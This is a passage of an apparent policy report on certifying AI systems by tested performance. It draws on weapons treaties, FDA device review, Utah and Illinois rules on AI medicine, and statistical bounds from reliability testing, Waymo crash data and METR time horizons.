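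Some countries have since left the ban treaties. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the cluster munition treaty (Human Rights Watch, *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty*, 2025). Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Ottawa Convention, with Poland's exit taking effect on February 20, 2026. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the convention for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this.

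These countries left because they feared Russia and thought the weapons would help them defend themselves. They did not need to believe that mines had become safer. An exception for mines that expire in 30 days might not have kept them from leaving, because such mines are poorly suited to a border that a country expects to guard for years. The fenced and monitored minefields that the 1996 protocol allows would probably have suited them better.

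The bans have still affected the countries that remain in the treaties. According to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), no member had been reported using cluster munitions since governments adopted the treaty banning them in 2008. But a ban does little for civilians when the countries fighting the largest wars are not members. The cluster munition treaty had 124 members in September 2026, when Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reported an increase in civilian casualties. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

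### What carries over to AI

The M85 submunition was simple compared with a frontier model. It had one function and an obvious way to fail, and experienced engineers had tested it thousands of times. Its failure rate in Lebanon was still about ten times what governments expected. Anyone who proposes to certify an AI weapon should have to explain why its test results would better predict its performance in the field.

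The dispute over "hazardous" duds is also likely to recur with AI. A developer could report only the errors that led to an attack on a civilian, and leave out cases where an operator caught the model misidentifying one. Those unreported errors could lead to attacks if the armed force later removed the operator.

Governments could limit harm through design, as the cluster munition exemption does. The Red Cross has proposed similar limits for autonomous weapons, restricting their targets and where and how long they operate. An inspector could check that a drone carries two missiles and shuts down after an hour. But many of a drone's limits would be in software, which its owner could change quickly, whereas a 292-gram bomblet can't be converted into a four-kilogram one. Inspecting the design also would not reveal whether the drone's AI model can recognize a soldier who is surrendering.

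The dud rate has no close equivalent in AI. A bomblet either explodes or does not, and the researchers in Lebanon could count failures a year later because the duds were still there. A targeting model can mistake a farmer for a fighter, miss a white flag or overlook a tank. These errors differ in seriousness, and a single percentage would not show which ones a system makes. Many would also be hard to count, because investigators would have to establish who the dead were and what the system had detected before it fired.

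The case for certification is also stronger for AI in one respect, because a developer can retrain a model that makes too many mistakes, while M85s in a warehouse could only get older. A ban based on the error rate of today's models could therefore become outdated much faster than one based on a shell's dud rate. To benefit from later improvements, a government would need a way to reconsider the ban, and neither the Ottawa Convention nor the cluster munition treaty provides for retesting a banned weapon.

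## What does medical device approval show about approving AI by performance?

American medical device law lets manufacturers win permission for a product by testing it, which the treaties on mines and cluster munitions do not. Since 1976, a company has generally needed the FDA's permission to sell a new device that poses more than a low risk, and it must produce evidence about the device to get it. In effect, each such device starts under a conditional prohibition that the FDA can lift for that product alone. The FDA's list of authorized devices now includes more than 1,600 AI products, but none uses generative AI, the kind that composes its own text or images.

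### From intended use to permission

A review starts from the device's intended use, the medical purpose the company sells it for. Software that sorts holiday photos is not a medical device, but similar software becomes one if a company sells it for finding melanomas. Intended use also limits what the company has to prove. A company that sells a device only for adults needs no evidence about children, but it cannot market the device for them.

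The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Bandages are in Class I, most AI that reads scans is in Class II, and pacemakers are in Class III. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. For the rest, the route depends on the risk and on whether a similar device is already on the market.

| Route | When a company uses it | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is legally on sale | The new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective as the old one |
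| De Novo | Nothing similar exists, and the risk is low or moderate | The FDA's general rules, plus any special ones for this type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives that assurance for this particular device |

The general legal standard for medical devices is "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness." A device is safe enough if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended. It is effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. Like Directive 3000.09, the standard sets no failure rate, so officials and companies have to work out figures for each device. But the FDA publishes summaries of its decisions, so outsiders can often see which figures a company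 had to meet.

The FDA has already allowed an AI system to make a very narrow diagnosis on its own, after a trial of its accuracy. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR through the De Novo pathway to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, without a clinician interpreting the images. Before the trial, the developers set thresholds requiring the system to catch more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, and the system scored 87.2% and 90.7%. The authorization covered only this task, in adults with diabetes, using a specified camera.

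Few AI devices have taken that route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices on an earlier version of the list, of which 1,195, or 96%, had come through 510(k). A 510(k) clearance offers only relative assurance, because a new scan reader has to match an older one, which may have qualified by matching an even older one. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* points out that clearance does not require prospective testing, in which researchers follow new patients instead of reusing old records. After several generations, a product can be quite different from the last one anybody tested on patients.

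### Updates agreed in advance

The FDA handles retraining better than the Pentagon does. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them.

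Suppose a company sells software that spots strokes on brain scans. Its change plan could allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, as long as every new version catches at least as many strokes as the authorized one on a fixed set of test scans. A version that also looked for tumors would need a new application, because its intended use would be different. The company and the FDA settle before the first update whether new weights alone call for a new review, which is unclear under Directive 3000.09.

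This works only if the company knows what is going to change. A company that builds its product on someone else's frontier model may find that the developer has replaced the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. Covington notes that the FDA has asked for ideas on how companies could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls.

### How much testing have AI devices had?

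The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 such devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. The evidence for these devices varies widely. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) described research on 903 of them, about three-quarters of which were for radiology. Only 505, or 55.9%, had a clinical performance study available when the FDA cleared them. Of those studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 prospective and 12 randomized trials.

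Retrospective testing is useful for software that reads scans, because a stored scan is the same image the software would have analyzed when the scan was taken. But it can't show what happens when a hurried radiologist starts to rely on the software, or when staff ignore its warnings.

After a device goes on sale, the manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, along with malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. If a device has a serious fault, the manufacturer usually recalls it voluntarily, though the FDA can order a recall. A software recall often means correcting the product, which may stay in use.

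Lee, Kramer, Sandri and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. They linked 60 of the devices to 182 recall events, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors, according to MedTech Dive. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, said the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials.

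That last point is weaker evidence than it seems, because most AI devices lack a trial. It is more useful to compare devices with and without clinical validation, and those without it did have more recalls. Among the 903 devices, those missing clinical information were also more likely to be recalled. But companies that skip trials may be careless in other ways, so it is hard to say how many recalls a trial would have prevented. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

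The recall rate, about 6% of devices, is also a poor guide to how many have serious faults, because a recall happens only when somebody notices a problem. If software overlooks a small tumor, the patient may learn of the tumor two years later and never connect the delay with the software. It is much easier to notice that an infusion pump has stopped working.

Dai suggested requiring proper human studies before sale or, failing that, giving "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work," according to Optometry Times (2025). The second idea suits AI fairly well. A company with an ordinary clearance has little reason to fund a study that could make its product look bad, and an expiry date would give it a reason to do so.

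### Software that never reaches the FDA

Much medical software needs no FDA authorization. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes from the definition of a medical device programs that handle billing and other administration, encourage a healthy lifestyle or store patient records. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, as long as it does not analyze medical images or signals and the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some other low-risk products.

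General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the system too. Their developers sell them for writing, coding and answering questions, and so can say the intended use is not medical, even though many people ask chatbots about symptoms.

Epic's sepsis model, which had not gone through FDA device review, shows what can go wrong without it. Epic, whose software holds patient records for a large share of American hospitals, supplied the model to warn staff when a patient might be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

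The researchers measured how often the model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not. Guessing would get this right half the time. Epic reported 76% to 83% in its own documents, but the researchers found 63% in Michigan. At the alert threshold they chose, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it flagged 18% of all stays. In 100 typical stays, about seven patients developed sepsis, and the hospital would have had to respond to 18 alerts to find two of them.

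Epic disputed the choice of alert level and later overhauled the model. FDA review might not have caught the problem, since a company can submit good results from hospitals that suit its product. But review would have required Epic to submit evidence to someone outside the company before hospitals relied on the alerts. This requirement was feasible, since the FDA authorized a different sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, through its De Novo pathway in 2024.

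### Why generative AI strains the idea of intended use

MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way." Regulators usually permit a device for an intended use after it has been tested for that use, which assumes that testers can roughly list the device's inputs and outputs. A generative device may accept any question, do several jobs and answer the same question differently on different days. This makes it hard to define the limits of its intended use.

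A company might sell a chatbot to help people with diabetes plan their meals, and a user might tell it that her chest hurts. If the chatbot ignores this, she may die of a heart attack. If it discusses possible causes, it is giving cardiology advice, which nobody tested. The company could program it to tell her to call an ambulance, but then testers would need to check that it recognizes an emergency however a frightened person describes one, and that it doesn't send too many people with indigestion to hospital.

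The FDA has been consulting on these problems for two years. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and their use in mental health in November 2025. At the second meeting, the FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes for depression and about over-the-counter versions, but no policy followed directly.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it said was neither guidance nor a change of policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the approach in the paper would judge risk on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, from only informing people to acting with no supervision. The second is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. An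 app that prescribed acne cream by itself would be high on the first scale and fairly low on the second, while one that set insulin doses by itself would be high on both.

The paper's boldest idea is to assess a generative device somewhat as a medical school and a licensing board assess a doctor. The device would first answer a standard set of test questions. The company would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, perhaps with actors playing patients or in "shadow" use, where the software runs alongside clinicians but nobody acts on its output. The device would be retested periodically after release.

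This could work for a product with too many uses to test individually. It also assumes that passing a hard test shows competence at easier tasks, which is safer to assume of people than of software. A doctor who passes a hard cardiology exam almost certainly knows that a heart attack is an emergency, but an AI model can fail an easy task after passing a difficult one.

In an objection from industry, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urges the FDA to drop broad claims of "competency" and test whether a device performs specific tasks under defined conditions. That would preserve the concept of intended use and produce clearer evidence. But a company could then honestly claim only the tasks it had tested, and a frontier model's main attraction is that it can do many others.

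Under its approach, the FDA would evaluate the finished product as patients or clinicians use it, "not the foundation model standing alone," according to a passage quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Approving a product would therefore not clear the underlying frontier model to act as a doctor. A developer such as OpenAI could voluntarily file information about its model for other companies to cite, but the file would not authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Two products built on the same model would each need their own evidence, which is sensible because instructions, data sources and safety filters can change a model's behavior considerably.

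**Less proof before sale, more monitoring afterwards**

The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Lenz points out that the agency has formally allowed this trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

The FDA is already trying something similar. Reuter (2026) reports in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* that the agency's TEMPO pilot exempts selected digital devices from certain premarket requirements while their makers collect data on Medicare patients. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) lists four participants, including the mental health companies Limbic and SonderMind, and reports the criticism that participants largely define their own safety limits. Monitoring can find problems that no trial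 would have found, but only after patients are exposed to them and only if someone records the errors. The same dependence on recording makes recall figures hard to interpret.

Companies and others sent the FDA more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington expects formal policy could take months or years. Key guidance took several years to appear after the agency's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019.

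### What Microsoft's simulated patients leave unproved

The rules remain unsettled, but the systems have improved a great deal. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which has several AI agents debate a case as a panel of doctors might. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

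The test was more realistic than a multiple-choice exam. The system started with a short description of the patient and had to ask questions and order tests, each with an estimated price, before giving a diagnosis. Park (2026), in the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the test included 304 of the very hard cases and that physicians without reference materials solved only 22% of them. The system also spent less on tests. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports that much of the improvement came from the underlying models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best, and that Microsoft's panel arrangement added to it.

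These results are very impressive, and they make it hard to argue that AI is too inaccurate to diagnose anyone. They would not be enough for a certificate, partly because the study compared the AI with physicians working outside their normal practice. Hospitals usually send cases this hard to specialists or to a team, and the study included neither.

The journal cases also differ from the patients a clinic sees on an ordinary day, because journals publish cases that are unusual and that doctors eventually solved. Nearly all people who come to a clinic with a headache have nothing serious. A system that is excellent at finding rare diseases might send too many of them for scans and biopsies, and testing it only on patients with rare diseases would not reveal this. The emergency cases address part of this problem because they came from records of real hospital visits.

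A simulated patient also gives clear answers, never forgets which pills she takes and cannot be harmed by a wrong diagnosis. The simulation "did not establish patient outcomes," according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). A correct diagnosis helps only if someone acts on it in time, and some correct diagnoses lead to treatment the patient would have been better without. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients. A prospective study of that kind would be far better evidence for a certificate than a few hundred more simulated cases.

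### Utah lets AI prescribe, and Illinois forbids AI therapy

States decide who may practice medicine or therapy, and they have acted without waiting for the FDA. Utah's pilots are the more detailed attempt to base permission on performance. In the acne pilot described earlier, physician review loosens after the first 100 patients and again after a second stage of 500.

Utah's main reason is access to care. New patients in large American cities wait about 26 days on average for an appointment, according to survey figures that Doctronic cited and Medical Economics (2026) repeated. About one in three Americans live in a "health-care desert," according to ASCO AI in Oncology. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. Nolla also hopes to free dermatologists to see patients who may have skin cancer. These are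 sales arguments as well as public health ones, but a patient who would otherwise go untreated doesn't need a system as good as the state's best dermatologist.

Nolla says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases before the pilot, ASCO AI in Oncology reports. On the early data, whether Doctronic's refill system would meet Utah's 95% benchmark for prescribing pilots depends on how one counts agreement. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician did not approve, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

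The lower figure may also reflect disagreement among physicians. In slides on the pilot, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, that disagreements mostly involved mild risks, and that the system tended to be too cautious. If two competent physicians disagree about one refill in ten, no system can agree with both of them on 95% of refills. However, the sample was small, and physicians on the program supplied the data.

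During the pilot, the state has removed one drug from the list and brought in outsiders to validate the company's figures. In April, the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that it wanted to involve the board more in vetting and oversight.

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, criticized Doctronic's contract as unclear about who is accountable if the AI injures somebody. She also warned of "scope creep," in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it received at the start, according to TechTarget. Nolla's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), addresses accountability by barring the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from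 the AI's outputs. On scope creep, it bars the company from offering anything outside its written proposal, but the parties can amend the proposal if they all sign, and the amendment clause doesn't require new test results.

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act forbids companies to offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, notes and similar support, but they may not let it conduct therapy with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. State officials said they wanted to protect patients from unqualified AI products and the jobs of licensed mental health workers.

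The patient safety argument is serious because people in therapy may be suicidal or delusional, and a chatbot that agrees with them too readily can make things worse. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot Tessa after it gave users weight-loss advice. Therapy also has no equivalent of Nolla's preapproved list of creams, because almost the entire treatment is open-ended conversation. Checking a therapy session takes longer than the minute a physician needs to check an acne prescription, because someone has to read the whole session.

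Yet there is some evidence that such systems can help. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial of Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, with 210 adults. Among participants with depression who used it for four weeks, symptoms fell by about half on average, considerably more than in the comparison group. Staff monitored the conversations for safety. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial did not show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, but for many people a waiting list is the realistic alternative. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the state cited its shortage of mental health care when it allowed another company, Legion, to use AI to renew certain antidepressants and other psychiatric drugs.

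The harm from refusing a system that works is easy to overlook because nobody has to report it. If Nolla's app harms a patient, Utah will hear about it and can stop the pilot, but no agency will record it as an effect of the Act when someone in Illinois gets worse during a four-month wait for a therapist. Some people will turn to a general-purpose chatbot while they wait. The Act does little to stop them because developers don't sell those chatbots as therapy, so it may steer people away from chatbots built and tested for therapy and toward ones that weren't.

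Illinois could reduce that downside while staying cautious, for example by letting clinics run supervised trials and reconsidering the ban if the results were good. Under the current law, a company with excellent trial results has nowhere to submit them and would have to persuade the legislature to amend the Act.

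## How many tests would a reliability certificate need?

Utah's first stage of checking covers 100 patients for Nolla's acne app, and originally covered 250 prescriptions for Doctronic's renewals. Even if a system made no mistakes in those cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% for Nolla or 1.2% for Doctronic. The same calculation sets a minimum number of tests for any certificate that relies on testing.

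### What a clean run shows

Suppose a system fails at its task with probability p on each trial. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of failure on the next, the system succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten trials in a row, so ten passes are weak evidence of reliability. Its chance of passing 100 in a row is about 1 in 38,000.

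By convention, statisticians reject a failure rate p if a system with that rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the confidence bound, which solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
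|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

A physician who takes a minute to check each prescription would need about 50 hours for 2,995 checks and about 25 working years for three million.

With one failure, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A company that planned for 2,995 clean trials but saw one failure could claim only that its system fails less than about once in 630 trials. The company would need roughly 1,750 more trials, all clean, to claim less than 1 in 1,000.

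Good systems can also fail the test. A system that fails an average of once in 10,000 tries is ten times better than a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires, but it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. Its maker will reasonably want to try again, but a certifier has to count every attempt. A system right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, and if its maker can run the test ten times and report only the best result, that chance rises to 40%.

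The trials also have to include cases where the failure that matters could occur. Pregnancy is one of Utah's hard stops. If ten of the first 250 patients were pregnant and the app stopped for all ten, the relevant sample size would be ten, and the app might still miss a quarter of pregnancies.

### Small failure rates add up

Frontier models increasingly work as agents that take many steps to finish a job. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

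To finish a 1,000-step job 95% of the time, an agent could make only about one mistake per 19,500 steps, and showing this would take about 58,000 error-free single-step trials. A certifier who tested whole jobs instead would need only 59 error-free ones, but at 1,000 steps each, that is about the same amount of work. Real agents do somewhat better than this because they catch some of their own mistakes and others are harmless, but how much better would have to be measured.

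### Why testing alone runs out

A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Testing a system against that target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot feasibly show that software is this reliable.

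They also argued that combining several programs would not avoid the need for testing. Three programs that each fail once in 1,000 hours would all fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours if their failures were independent. But showing that they are independent takes about as much testing as measuring the combined system directly, and there was already evidence that they often aren't. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million test cases (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, 1986). The versions failed together far more often than chance would explain, since programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases.

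Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If you know almost nothing about a system beforehand and it runs for a year without failing, it has only about an even chance of running another year without failing. To justify a claim about the next thousand years, you would need either a vast amount of testing or some other reason to believe the claim.

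Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND applied the arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). There were then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Showing that self-driving cars have a lower rate would take 275 million miles without a death, and 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' actual fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if that rate were close to the human one. Human drivers kill many people in total but very few per mile, so it takes a lot of driving to show that a car is safer.

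These authors argued that nobody could show by testing alone that the systems were safe enough. None of them thought that the systems must be unsafe.

### Ways to manage with fewer tests

**Prior evidence.** In Bayesian statistics, you start with probabilities for the possible failure rates, called the prior, and update them as results come in. The prior can count as trials already run. With one common kind of prior, earlier evidence equivalent to 2,000 clean trials leaves 995 to run for a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000.

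The method is sound, and it would be wasteful to ignore what engineers know. But somebody has to decide whether the earlier evidence counts as 2,000 trials or 200, and the company seeking the certificate has an interest in the higher number. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that when the reliability target is extreme, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. After 1,000 hours of testing, you can believe that a system will run for a million hours without failure only if you more or less believed it beforehand.

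Aviation regulators approve flight software largely by examining how engineers specified, wrote and checked it. Design can also make some failures impossible. If the software around Nolla's app restricts it to a short list of creams, it doesn't take three million trials to show that the app won't prescribe morphine.

This is the most promising reply for frontier models, though it applies mainly to the parts of the system around the model. Engineers can verify a list of permitted drugs or a boundary on a map, but they have no comparable way to prove that a neural network will recognize a rash.

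A certificate could require a system to do better than the people who now do the job. If they make a serious mistake once in 100 cases, 299 trials without one are enough. People are less reliable than many safety targets assume. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points to research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 tries.

The comparison needs a human error rate measured on similar cases, and someone has to decide which humans to include. The average crash rate for drivers, for example, includes crashes by people who were drunk or looking at their phones. Researchers can at least estimate that rate from police reports, but there is no obvious equivalent for how often soldiers mistake a farmer for a fighter.

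Utah's pilots collect evidence while physicians still check the system, which should protect patients during the test. If Doctronic's system made no serious errors with the 1,250 patients in its first two stages, the upper bound on its serious error rate would fall to about 0.24%.

This works only if supervisors are good at catching errors and the errors they catch count as failures. Evidence also builds up slowly once supervisors check only some of the outputs. If physicians review 5% of renewals, the system has to issue about 60,000 renewals before they have reviewed 2,995.

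### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's robotaxis are the best case for certification by exposure. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance, they had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, regardless of who was at fault, which is 95% fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. Waymo publishes its data, so outsiders can reproduce the analysis.

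A difference that large is very unlikely to be luck, and a regulator would be wrong to ignore it. But the evidence is much stronger in some cities than in others. Waymo's tables show no serious crashes in three of its five cities, so the zero-failure bound applies to each of those three.

| City | Miles without a driver | Human drivers' serious crashes per million miles | Highest Waymo rate compatible with none |
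|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Waymo's record passes easily in Los Angeles and barely in Austin. In Atlanta, a perfect record over 8.6 million miles does not yet show that Waymo is safer than human drivers, because cars only as safe as human drivers would have had a fair chance of matching it. A certifier might reasonably count the Los Angeles results as prior evidence for Atlanta. The tables could also be missing a crash, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown until it can get the police report.

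Reliability is even harder to show for deaths. Waymo has driven about the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure assumes no deaths and a national benchmark. The company says it does not have enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it relies partly on simulation. When its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, the software avoided all of them in place of the car that started the crash, and 82% in place of the other car.

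An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo's own figures for crashes with injuries show a 90% reduction in San Francisco, one of its best cities. The two studies probably count different crashes, which is a good reason to set the definition of failure before anyone sees the results.

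This evidence comes from limited conditions. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. Remote staff can also give a car extra information when it meets something confusing, so the record reflects the cars and that support together.

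Before each software release, Waymo evaluates the new version and compiles a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. It uses its crash record to check whether that process works, not to approve new releases. This order seems right, since the decision to carry the first passengers has to be made before there are 271 million miles of evidence.

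### Where frontier models strain the assumptions

The zero-failure bound assumes that trials are independent, that the system stays the same, and that test cases represent real use. Waymo can approximately meet these assumptions, but each is harder to meet with a frontier model.

#### Independent trials

A tester learns less from rerunning a model on the same task than from giving it a new one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running 100 tasks 30 times each would therefore produce 3,000 results but much less information than running 3,000 different tasks.

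Deploying many copies of a model creates the same problem after release. Imagine 1,000 drones that run the same model, each flying one mission a day and misidentifying a target on one mission in 1,000. If the drones fail independently, about one will make a mistake on a typical day. But if the mistake comes from an unusual kind of low sunlight that occurs one day in 1,000, nothing goes wrong for years and then all 1,000 drones fail on the same afternoon, even though the average failure rate is the same.

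Testing those drones 3,000 times in ordinary light would produce no failures and a low upper bound on their failure rate, but the tests would in effect sample only one weather condition. Having three copies vote on each target would not help, since all three would be wrong together. Human soldiers also share training and prejudices, but they differ from each other far more than copies of the same model do.

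#### A system that stays the same

After each update, a certifier has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts. Counting all of it is too generous, but discarding it entirely would make frequent updates impractical.

Waymo pools its software releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. To show from scratch that one release had fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash, which a fleet driving millions of miles a week could cover in weeks. To show the same for deaths, it would need slightly more miles than it has ever driven, by Kalra and Paddock's figure.

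A developer can run three million text prompts cheaply and repeat them for every release, which nobody could do with artillery shells. Marking the answers is harder. If an automatic grader wrongly passes one bad answer in ten, the true failure rate may be higher than the measured rate. If it wrongly fails one good answer in 1,000 and the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, false alarms will outnumber real failures by about ten to one. Experts can mark more accurately, but marking all three million answers would take them 25 working years.

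#### Representative cases

The bound holds only if the test cases are drawn from the same mix that the system will meet in use. Norway's M85 test gave an upper bound of about 1.3%, far below the failure rate in Lebanon. More trials on the same gravel would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

Waymo largely avoids this problem by measuring real trips. A frontier model that accepts any request has no natural list of cases to sample from, so the approved conditions of use have to define one. A task like "Renew these 20 drugs for adults whose recent blood tests are on file" is specific enough to sample from, unlike "Help with medicine."

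### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

METR's time horizons are among the best-known measures of what frontier models can do, but they are easy to misread as measures of reliability. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model is predicted to complete with a given probability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

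A model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person three days is very useful if someone can check the results and discard the failures. A certificate is for uses where nobody will check, and no one would certify a system that is right only half the time to choose targets or prescribe drugs.

Horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. METR models success with an S-shaped curve, on which the horizon at success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in METR's March analysis, but its 80% horizon was a little over an hour.

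Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of less than half a minute, but that figure isn't a reliable measurement. A few odd failures on very easy tasks can lower the curve, and other reasonable curves give an 80% horizon up to twice as long. Nobody can therefore estimate a 99% horizon reliably from the existing data. METR does not publish one, and explains that it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Its suite at the time had about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. Ruling out a 1% failure rate at just one length would take 299 different tasks with no failures.

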